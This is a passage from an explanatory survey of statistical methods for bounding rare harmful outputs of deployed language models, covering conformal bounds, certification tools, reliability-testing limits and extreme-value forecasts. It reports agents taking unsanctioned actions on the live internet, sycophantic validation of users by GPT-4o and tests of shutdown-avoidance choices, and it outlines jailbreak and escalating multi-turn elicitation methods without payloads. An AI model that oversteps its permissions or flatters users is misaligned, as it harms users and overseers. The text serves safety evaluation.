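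In a running service, CVaR is harder to control than an average because each new answer can change which answers belong to the worst 1%. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for controlling CVaR in this setting, tested on toxic output among other things.

### Who bears the risk, and how bad the harm is

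Users and those responsible for them, such as parents or doctors, care about the risk to one person. For a user u, it is the chance of at least one harmful answer over that user's own queries:

1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)), with the product taken over the queries of u

Suppose the mixed service has a million users who each send ten queries a day. If the sensitive prompts are spread evenly among them, each user has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of receiving a harmful answer within a year. If the sensitive prompts all come from the same 1,000 people, who are ill or in crisis and ask about nothing else, each of those people has a 31% chance within a year, and everyone else has a chance of about 1 in 27,000. The average risk and the expected count are the same in both cases.

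Zollo and colleagues also bound measures of such inequality. One is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone bears the same loss and close to 1 if a few people bear nearly all of it. When the sensitive prompts come from 1,000 people, 0.1% of users bear 91% of the expected harm, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.91.

All these quantities can treat an insult and a fatal error as one harmful output each. A regulator weighing costs and benefits, or an insurer setting a premium, needs severity-weighted harm. This replaces the yes-or-no label with a severity score s(y) for each answer y:

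Σ D(x) · E[s(y)]

Here E[s(y)] is the average severity of the model's answers to prompt x, including harmless answers. Weighting by severity can change which prompts account for most of the harm. If harmful answers to the mixed service's ordinary prompts are wrong drug doses with a severity of 100, and harmful answers to its sensitive prompts are insults with a severity of 1, the ordinary prompts cause 9% of the harmful outputs but 91% of the weighted harm.

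The mean of a graded loss in Zollo and colleagues' framework has this form. Their method assumes that the loss has a maximum, usually 1, which is awkward when the worst conceivable answer is a million times worse than a typical bad one. If a thousand harmless answers have put the rate of harm below 0.3%, the average severity could still be as high as 0.3% of the maximum, because every harmful answer could have the maximum severity.

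### When failures share a cause

Expected counts add up whether or not the failures are correlated. A service might normally give no harmful outputs, but give 110 on one day in a hundred because of a faulty update. It would average 1.1 a day, or about 400 a year, the same as the mixed service, so the two would have the same average risk. But its chance of at least one harmful output on a given day would be 1%, compared with 67% for the mixed service.

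The average risk does not determine the chance of at least one harmful output, even when all outputs are independent draws. Suppose every ordinary prompt keeps its risk of 10⁻⁸, and exactly one query a day is a prompt that the model always answers harmfully. The expected count is again 1.1, but the chance of at least one harmful output is 100%. For a fixed expected count, independent draws give the lowest chance when all prompts are equally risky, and only a shared cause can make it lower.

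The chance of at least one failure never exceeds the expected count, however the failures depend on one another. If the expected count is 0.01 a year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is at most 1%, even if all the failures come from one bad update. This limit is useful only when the expected count is below 1, so it doesn't help with the mixed service.

Shared causes are common. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to one Claude model in the worst hour. The error lowered the quality of answers, and InfoQ mentions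 no safety failures, but a fault in a safety filter could spread the same way.

Faults like these can also mislead a tester. Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent but warns that shared model state or temporary server problems may make them correlated, in which case the calculated uncertainty would be too small. For example, a thousand answers without a failure, all collected in an hour when the system was working normally, are poor evidence about an hour with a routing error.

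Insurers need to know whether losses are likely to occur separately or all at once. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), conventional insurance relies on losses being roughly independent across customers. Thousands of unrelated companies now use the same few models for hiring, lending and medical work, so one defect could cause losses at all of them at once. CSIS compares this with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, where private insurers have needed government support. An insurer that knew only the average risk could not tell how much money to hold in reserve for many simultaneous losses.

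### Answers, conversations, users and agent runs

The same events give different rates depending on the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of users active in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.03% and 0.15%. These rates count signs of distress or attachment in users, and the model may have answered well, but rates of harmful answers also depend on the unit. A company could make the risk look smaller by quoting the rate per message.

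No fixed factor converts one rate into another. If the mixed service's conversations contain ten answers each, and each harmful answer falls in a separate conversation, about 1.1 in a million conversations contain a harmful answer. If a model that has given one harmful answer tends to give more in the same conversation, the same number of harmful answers is spread over fewer conversations, and the rate per conversation is lower. Counts of conversations or users are more useful than counts of answers for estimating how many incidents or people are involved.

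Conversations are harder to test than single answers because each answer influences what the user writes next. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user, but any lack of realism in the simulation would add error. Testing only opening messages can miss failures that appear later. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, and that ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline at first but answer differently after many messages.

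AI agents carry out a task through a long series of model calls and actions, so an operator deciding whether to let one run unattended needs the rate of bad behavior per run, not per call. CSIS cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs (8%). If each run had involved a thousand model calls, with one bad call in each of the ten, the rate per call would have been about 0.008%.

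### Harms that do not add up

A count of harmful answers misses some harms because the judge labels each answer harmless on its own. For example, a user might ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure in ten separate chats, each framed as ordinary chemistry, and then combine the answers. If the judge would label every answer the model could give to those prompts harmless, the per-prompt risks are all zero, and so are their average and the expected count of harmful answers. A judge would have to see all ten chats together to detect the harm, and even then it would miss any parts the user got from another company's model.

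Harm to one person can also build up slowly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, users had it write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Each message would look like ordinary writing help, but a user who relies on them may never learn to communicate independently. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still mean up to 100,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million.

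They argue that single instances may seem harmless but compound when repeated, since people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations shaped by them. Privacy limits restricted the study to single transcripts, so it couldn't distinguish a user's twentieth conversation of this kind from the first. User complaints would be a poor way to fill this gap, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the interactions flagged as potentially disempowering. OpenAI reports a related difficulty within conversations, where signals of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk.

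The harm from a slight bias repeated to millions of people is also hard to add up. Suppose a model describes one side of a ballot question a little more warmly than the other, and one reader in a thousand changes their vote as a result. No single answer is clearly unfair, but among a million readers, a thousand would change their votes. A severity-weighted sum could give each answer a tiny score, but the harm is not proportional to the number of answers, because a thousand votes may decide a close election and make no difference in a lopsided one.

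Comparing groups of answers can reveal some biases of this kind, but only between groups that someone has thought to compare. Zollo and colleagues' framework can bound the difference in loss between groups of users, such as those defined by race, gender or income. An employer could similarly compare the scores a hiring assistant gives to matched applications from men and women, which might reveal a bias even if each score looks reasonable by itself.

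## Generalizing from sampled prompts to a known prompt distribution

When a judge can label each answer on its own, a tester can estimate a service's average risk from a sample. This is easiest when the tester draws every prompt independently from D, the distribution the claim is about, because the sample then differs from the service's traffic only by chance. (Obtaining D for a real service is a separate problem.) Even then, the number of different prompts limits what the tester can claim, however much the tester learns about each one.

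### New prompts or more answers per prompt

Suppose the tester draws n prompts, samples k answers to each, and averages the n shares of harmful answers to estimate the average risk. By the law of total variance, each share has variance Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/k. The shares are independent, so averaging them divides this by n, which gives the variance stated earlier:

Var[p(x)]/n + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(nk)

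With a fixed budget of N = nk answers, this equals

(k · Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]) / N

which is smallest when k = 1. For estimating the average risk, the best plan is therefore one answer each to as many prompts as possible.

How much precision a tester loses by departing from this plan depends on the service. If one prompt in a thousand always yields harm and the rest never do, the second term is zero, and taking 100 answers per prompt makes the variance 100 times larger. On the mixed service, where ordinary prompts have a risk of 10⁻⁸ and sensitive ones 10⁻⁴, the same choice raises the variance by less than 1%. If a new prompt costs far more than another answer, perhaps because someone has to strip personal details from it, a tester could reasonably take several answers per prompt on a service like this.

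But the tester does not know beforehand which kind of service it is, and an upper bound has to hold for both. The chance that k answers to a random prompt are all clean is E[(1 − p(x))^k]. This is at most 1 − R, and it equals 1 − R if every prompt has a risk of either 0 or 1. So if every answer in a test with n prompts is clean, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on R of about 3/n, whatever the value of k.

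| Clean test | Answers | 95% upper bound on average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 answer each | 300 | 1.0% |
| 300 prompts, 3,000 answers each | 900,000 | 1.0% |
| 900,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 900,000 | 0.00033% |

Other quantities need several answers per prompt, or a bound for each prompt. With one answer per prompt, a tester cannot distinguish the mixed service from the even one, and so cannot estimate the share of prompts above a risk threshold, the worst-query risk, or the average of p(x) over the riskiest prompts. In principle, two answers per prompt are enough to measure the spread of p(x), because the share of prompts with two harmful answers estimates E[p(x)²]. On the mixed service, that share is about one in 100 billion, so for rare harms a tester would need importance sampling or a similar method.

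### BEAVER's certificate for a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues use BEAVER to estimate how much of a prompt distribution is risky. They built a distribution themselves for each task. For the privacy task, they took 50 requests to complete an email address and paired each with 200 sets of system instructions, which gave 10,000 equally likely prompts. A program generated the instructions from a short text that gives the model a role, such as an assistant restoring corrupted records. After each sentence of that text, the program inserted each of 20 pressuring sentences, such as an order not to redact the address, with a probability of 5%.

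They then drew 300 prompts independently, ran BEAVER on each, and counted those it proved risky, meaning the probability of a violation was above 10%. BEAVER returns the same result each time it checks a prompt, so the count follows a binomial distribution and the Clopper–Pearson method applies. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 145 of the 300 privacy prompts risky, which gives a 95% interval of 42.6% to 54.1%. The other four models had slightly higher counts, so for each model tested, at least 42% of the adversarial privacy contexts are risky. The lower limits ranged from 27% to 46% on insecure code, and from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma on toxicity.

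The upper end of these intervals limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER would prove risky. It does not support a safety claim, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval runs from 14% to 23%. An upper limit on the share that is truly risky has to count the 104 undecided prompts as risky too, which raises the limit to about 58%.

Sampling was not strictly necessary for distributions this small. Wadhwa and colleagues report an average of 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt when they ran many at once. At that speed, BEAVER could check all 10,000 in little more than an hour, with no sampling error. A certificate based on 300 prompts is more useful when the distribution is too large to list, such as the traffic of a public service. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish such figures with a model so that adopters can recompute them for the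 prompts they expect to serve.

### Turning the certificate into a safety claim

An operator usually wants a limit on the danger, not proof of it. Suppose a method like BEAVER proved that all 300 sampled prompts had a risk of at most 0.001. By the formula for clean trials, the operator could be 95% confident that at most 0.99% of the distribution would fail to get this certificate. Nothing limits the risk of those remaining prompts, so the operator has to allow for a risk of 1:

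R(D) ≤ 0.9901 × 0.001 + 0.0099 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The bound on the average risk is 1.1%, eleven times the bound for each tested prompt. Almost all of it comes from untested prompts. Certifying the 300 prompts at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would only lower the bound to 0.99%. The operator would need about 3,000 prompts, all certified at one in a thousand, to lower it to 0.2%.

One clean answer to each of the 300 prompts would also have given a bound of 0.99%, with far less work. But the certificates also support the claim that at least 99% of prompts have a risk of no more than 0.1%, which is useful to an operator who worries that people will send the same prompt hundreds of times.

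The calculation assumes that every certificate is correct. BEAVER's bounds are correct given its judge and settings, but a bound estimated by sampling can be wrong, and with 300 such bounds there are many chances for error. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the bounds. An operator who wants 95% confidence overall could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the draw of the prompts and 2.5% for all the per-prompt bounds together, or 0.0083% per bound. Each prompt then needs about 9,400 clean answers instead of 2,995 to support a bound of 0.001, and the average-risk bound rises to 1.3%.

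The correction requires fewer trials if the claim is only about the distribution and not about each of the 300 prompts. A prompt with a risk above 0.001 has less than a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure, so at least 95% of such prompts would fail the test. If at most 0.99% of all prompts would fail, then at most 0.99%/0.95, or 1.05%, can have a risk above the limit. The bound on average risk is then about 1.15%. This argument assumes that errors for different prompts are independent, so it does not cover a judge that overlooks the same kind of harm in every test.

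Comparisons between models also need a correction. Wadhwa and colleagues' 42% figure combines five intervals, each with its own chance of error. With their 99% intervals, the chance that any of the five lower limits is too high is at most 2.5%, and the lowest of those limits is still 40.8%.

### Bounds for a chatbot's instructions

Zollo and colleagues bound measures of the whole distribution without computing a bound for each prompt. Their method, Prompt Risk Control, helps an operator choose among candidate sets of standing instructions. The operator supplies a sample of user queries, runs the model on them with each candidate, and gives every answer a loss between 0 and 1. The method then computes an upper bound on the chosen risk measure for each candidate and discards those whose bound is above the operator's limit. With twenty candidates, any of the twenty bounds could be wrong, so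 the error allowance again has to cover all of them.

For the average loss, the simplest bound they use is Hoeffding's, which adds

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

to the average in the sample, where δ is the allowed chance of error. With 3,500 queries, one candidate and δ = 5%, the addition is about 0.021. An operator may accept that margin for an average toxicity score, but it is far too wide for rare harms. With yes-or-no labels, 3,500 clean trials put the risk below 0.086%. Zollo and colleagues also tried a sharper formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which came closer to the measured error rate in a programming test.

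For tail measures, they bound value at risk for every share of answers at once. An operator can use the resulting curve to bound CVaR and several other measures without a further correction, and can also bound the Gini coefficient with a matching lower curve.

The chatbot test in Prompt Risk Control used 3,500 queries from a public data set that Anthropic had released for training helpful and harmless assistants. The researchers tested 20 candidate sets of instructions for the language model Flan-T5-XXL and required, with 95% confidence, that 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The instructions with the best average helpfulness broke this limit on a separate set of test queries, where the answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity advised a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the instructions that Prompt Risk Control selected, the toxicity scores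 met the limit, and the model declined the same request.

In this test, the distribution was that of Anthropic's data set. An operator who used the method would choose the distribution by supplying the queries, and the bound would hold only if they were drawn independently from the traffic the chatbot will receive. The model and its temperature must also stay the same. Zollo and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the prompts change. If no candidate passes, the operator may have to improve the model first. Zollo and colleagues caution that their bounds give no guarantee to each individual user.

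### Certificates for biased answers and dangerous conversations

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, which bounds the probability that a model gives unbiased answers when prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention. In one trial, the model might receive the same random prefix and unfinished sentence about a profession twice, once referring to a man and once to a woman. An automatic detector compares the two answers for bias. Each certificate in the paper is a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval calculated from 50 trials.

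Chaudhary and colleagues designed three distributions of prefixes. The first consists of random tokens. The second mixes known jailbreaks (texts written to get round a model's safety training) by inserting instructions from one into another and replacing some tokens at random. The third adds noise to the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model, which is possible only with open models. They describe the results as statements about average behavior, because they did not select the prefixes to be the worst possible.

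The distribution made a large difference. GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.9% of the time when the unmodified main jailbreak preceded the gender prompts. With prefixes from the jailbreak mixture, the lower and upper limits on the rate of unbiased answers averaged 80% and 96% for GPT-4, and 22% and 42% for Mistral-7B.

Even the best results are compatible with a model that gives biased answers 7% of the time. With random tokens in front of the gender prompts, all nine models had average lower limits of about 92% or 93% on the probability of an unbiased answer, and average upper limits of 100%. Fifty trials without a biased answer give a lower limit of 92.9%, the highest possible with that many trials. The detector adds more uncertainty, since it agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases.

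A related method, C3LLM, applies the same statistics to whole conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) took 68 dangerous requests about chemical or biological weapons and cybercrime from a public benchmark. For each request, they had language models write less direct questions on related subjects, often by way of a person or book, and kept 100 of these questions. They linked questions with similar meanings and defined several rules for drawing a sequence of questions. One rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak before a question. Others follow the links, either freely or toward a question close to the dangerous request. An adaptive rule tends to move closer to that request after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

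The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each request and rule. A conversation counted as catastrophic if GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that at least one answer revealed the dangerous information. The interval therefore bounds the chance that a conversation contains such an answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median lower and upper limits were 72% and 94% under the random rule. For Claude Sonnet 4, they were 3% and 21% under the random rule and 20% and 47% under the adaptive rule.

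Wang and colleagues wrote the rules and had models write the questions, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary users. A fixed rule still gives independent trials, even when it reacts to the model's answers, because each conversation starts afresh. But under the adaptive rule, different models receive different questions, which can explain part of the difference in their results. As in the bias study, the sample size also restricts how low the upper limit can be. Amazon's Nova Premier had median lower and upper limits of 0% and 7.1% on cybercrime under two of the rules, which is what 50 conversations without a failure give. That result does not rule out a 7% chance per conversation of explaining a serious cyberattack, which would be unacceptable in almost any service.

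### How far testing alone can go

A developer can run many more than 50 trials. Safety engineers worked out decades ago how much reliability they could demonstrate by running more trials, because regulators were asking for extremely reliable software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that an airliner have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

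They consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. In the same year, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods also require far too much testing, including for fault-tolerant software.

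For a chatbot, enough testing is sometimes feasible. Showing with 95% confidence that a service's average risk is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, the figure for the mixed service, takes about 27 million clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful answer, each with a new prompt. The mixed service handles that many queries in less than three days. But it would probably fail the test itself, because it would produce about three harmful answers in 27 million, and only one such test in twenty would be clean. To have a 90% chance of passing, a service would need a true risk of about 4 in a billion, which is 28 times lower than the claimed limit. Stricter claims are again impractical to test. Showing that the chance of any harmful output in a year is below 1% would take a trillion clean trials, equal to about 270 years of the service's traffic.

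Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument after 20 years and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. This shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the rule for recognizing a failure, which for a language model is the judge. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 270,000 false alarms in 27 million trials, and people would need 4,500 hours to review them at a minute each. If the judge missed half of all harmful answers, the true upper bound would be twice the calculated one.

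A developer that retrains a model after finding a harmful answer would have to restart its 27 million trials, unless it had other grounds for trusting the new version. The same problem arises when a conventional program is repaired. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the risk. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure.

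Littlewood and Strigini also examine whether other evidence, such as a good track record, could replace the missing tests. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases in a row, this is 11/12, or about 92%, which is well short of near certainty.

Another candidate is a second, separately built safeguard. Suppose a model answers harmfully once in 10,000 queries and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. Together they would let through one harmful answer in 10 million queries, but only if the filter's misses are independent of the model's failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. An oddly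 worded request could cause both the model and the filter to fail.

The limit in the 1993 paper depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required, and it changes as testing becomes cheaper. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the view, common among critics and supporters, that the paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Adding prior evidence

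Testing takes less time if the tester already has good reasons to trust the system. Bayesian statistics accounts for this with a prior, a probability distribution that describes the tester's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. But when a test finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argued that dependability claims will still involve expert judgment because certainty about safety is rarely possible.

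Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less input from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states the lowest failure rate that is physically possible and a probability θ that the actual rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a bound p.

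For a test without failures, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where clean trials do the least to separate good systems from bad ones. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues ask how far a car must drive without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver, whose rate is about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The classical answer is 275 million miles. Under their Bayesian method, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million, because the method makes no favorable assumption about the remaining 90% of the probability. The two approaches require the same mileage when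 prior confidence is about 49%.

The same formula applies when an operator wants to claim an average risk below 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. With 90% prior confidence that the risk is 100 times lower than that, the operator needs 6.9 million clean trials instead of 27 million. With 10% prior confidence, the operator needs 47 million.

Most of the reduction in testing comes from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system that stops the vehicle and does not rely on machine learning. Engineers could verify such a system by conventional methods and look up how often similar systems later turned out to have faults. An equivalent for an open chatbot is hard to find, because a filter for harmful answers has to judge their meaning and is usually a learned model itself.

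The method also can't support any claim stronger than the engineering goal, however long the test, and it requires much more testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

Zhao and colleagues assume that every mile carries the same probability of failure and that the miles are independent. They relax this for a car that receives an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. This is because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met the engineering goal, but states only how the new version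 compares with the old. A chatbot developer who carries test results over from one model version to the next must make the same kind of judgment.

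## Forecasting the riskiest prompts among billions

A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the share of dangerous prompts, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous the worst ones are. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model comply with a harmful request. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, while a service that answers 10 million queries a day receives about ten.

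When every answer in the test is harmless, the per-prompt risks still provide information that the labels don't. The highest risk might be one in a billion in one such test and one in a thousand in another. If the risks in the second test also climb steeply from the tenth highest to the highest, a larger set of prompts will probably contain even riskier ones. Hydrologists reason the same way when they estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, and Jones and colleagues apply it to prompts.

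### A line through the highest risks

The tester starts by estimating p(x) for m prompts, drawn from the distribution that the service will face, and converts each risk into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a risk of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a risk of 1% has −1.5, and a risk of 50% has 0.4. The score has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast on this scale converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

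The survival function S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores its logarithm is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative, so each equal step up in score divides the share of prompts by the same factor. The assumption comes from a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three distributions after rescaling. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival function is linear in the tail.

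Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that risk scores should belong to the Gumbel case. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is a weak form of optimization, and language model losses fall along a similar line as developers train with more computation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. The score that one prompt in n exceeds then follows from setting S to 1/n:

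ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b in this formula, but their own equation for the line gives a plus.)

In this invented example, a tester has measured 999 prompts. The fit uses the five highest scores instead of ten to keep the example short. By a common convention, the tester assumes that the i-th highest of m scores marks the top i/(m + 1) of all prompts.

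| Rank | Risk p | Score ψ | Share of prompts | Log of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.04% | −2.06 | 2 in 1,000 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 0.02% | −2.14 | 3 in 1,000 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.01% | −2.22 | 4 in 1,000 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.008% | −2.24 | 5 in 1,000 | −5.30 |

Least squares gives a = −4.97 and b = −16.48. For one prompt in a million, log n is 13.82, so the score is −0.54 and the risk is 18%. The same line gives these forecasts:

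| One prompt in | Forecast risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 6.6% |
| 1 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 65% |

No prompt in the test had a risk above 0.1%, but the tester should expect a few prompts in a large service to produce harmful output routinely. The line also gives the expected frequency of prompts above a given risk. About one prompt in 89 million, for example, should produce harmful output more than half the time. To forecast the chance of at least one harmful output, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They draw n risks at random, taking the common ones from the test and the rare ones from the line, and combine them.

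The example also shows how much the forecast depends on a few measurements. If the riskiest test prompt had a risk of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one prompt in a million would be 37% instead of 18%. A line based on ten scores is steadier than one based on five, but it still depends heavily on chance.

Even if the value for "one prompt in n" is exact, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it. To reduce that chance to 5%, a tester has to read the line at 20n, which gives a value of 39% for a million prompts. This accounts for chance variation in which prompts arrive, but not for error in the line itself. The method supplies no confidence level, so its forecasts cannot serve as upper bounds.

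### Tests on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tried the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. The researchers removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, then split the rest into small evaluation sets and larger sets that simulated deployment.

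In the main tests, the risk of a query was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information. This probability can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model, which makes it practical to test 100,000 queries. But it ignores every other wording of the same answer, so it is a proxy for harm rather than a judge's assessment of the model's answers. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. All date from 2024 and are well behind current systems.

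For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary prompts therefore determine the shape of the tail, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten highest scores.

| Forecast of the worst-query risk | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

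The Gumbel forecasts from 900 evaluation queries to 90,000 deployment queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, that share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Those misses were on very small probabilities, because a model rarely produces one exact sentence, and the average error in the probability was below 0.02.

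An underestimate is the more dangerous error, since it can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it looks. The Gumbel method made fewer underestimates, partly because its fit is biased. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the usual convention treats the highest test scores as more common than they are on average, so the fitted line climbs too fast. On a perfectly straight tail, with ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected among 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on this bias as a safety margin, because its size varies with the settings and the shape of the tail.

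The gap between the methods was wider for the other two quantities. Forecasts of how many queries exceed a risk threshold used only the probability of the key word, and their average error was about 0.8 powers of ten with the Gumbel method and 3.7 with the log-normal method. For the chance of at least one output with the target sentence, the errors were 1.3 and 2.5.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as useful if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for the simple assumption that the highest risk in the test would remain the highest. When a deployment query had a risk above 50% but no test query did, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. The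 errors are so much smaller partly because the experiment covered only risks that a few hundred samples can detect and deployments of at most 10,000 queries.

The method also worked on prompts with no hostile intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. The tested model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and the risk was its probability of choosing the misaligned option. On single questions, the method's forecasts of the highest risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. When no instructions in the test had pushed the risk above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. On averages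 over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

Forecasts this rough can still guide a decision. In another test, a red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) had to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecast led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

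### A forecast without extrapolation

Angell and colleagues use the simpler formula given earlier for the chance that at least one of n independent new prompts exceeds a risk threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, that chance is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues take F directly from the test, without fitting a line or making any other assumption about the tail. The formula therefore cannot forecast risks above that of the riskiest test prompt. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1, so the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts.

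They tested it on the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% as the evaluation set and the other 70% as the deployment set, and the forecasts closely matched the deployment set at several thresholds. Their title for this result, "Predicting Worst-Case Risk on Unseen Queries", overstates what the test can show.

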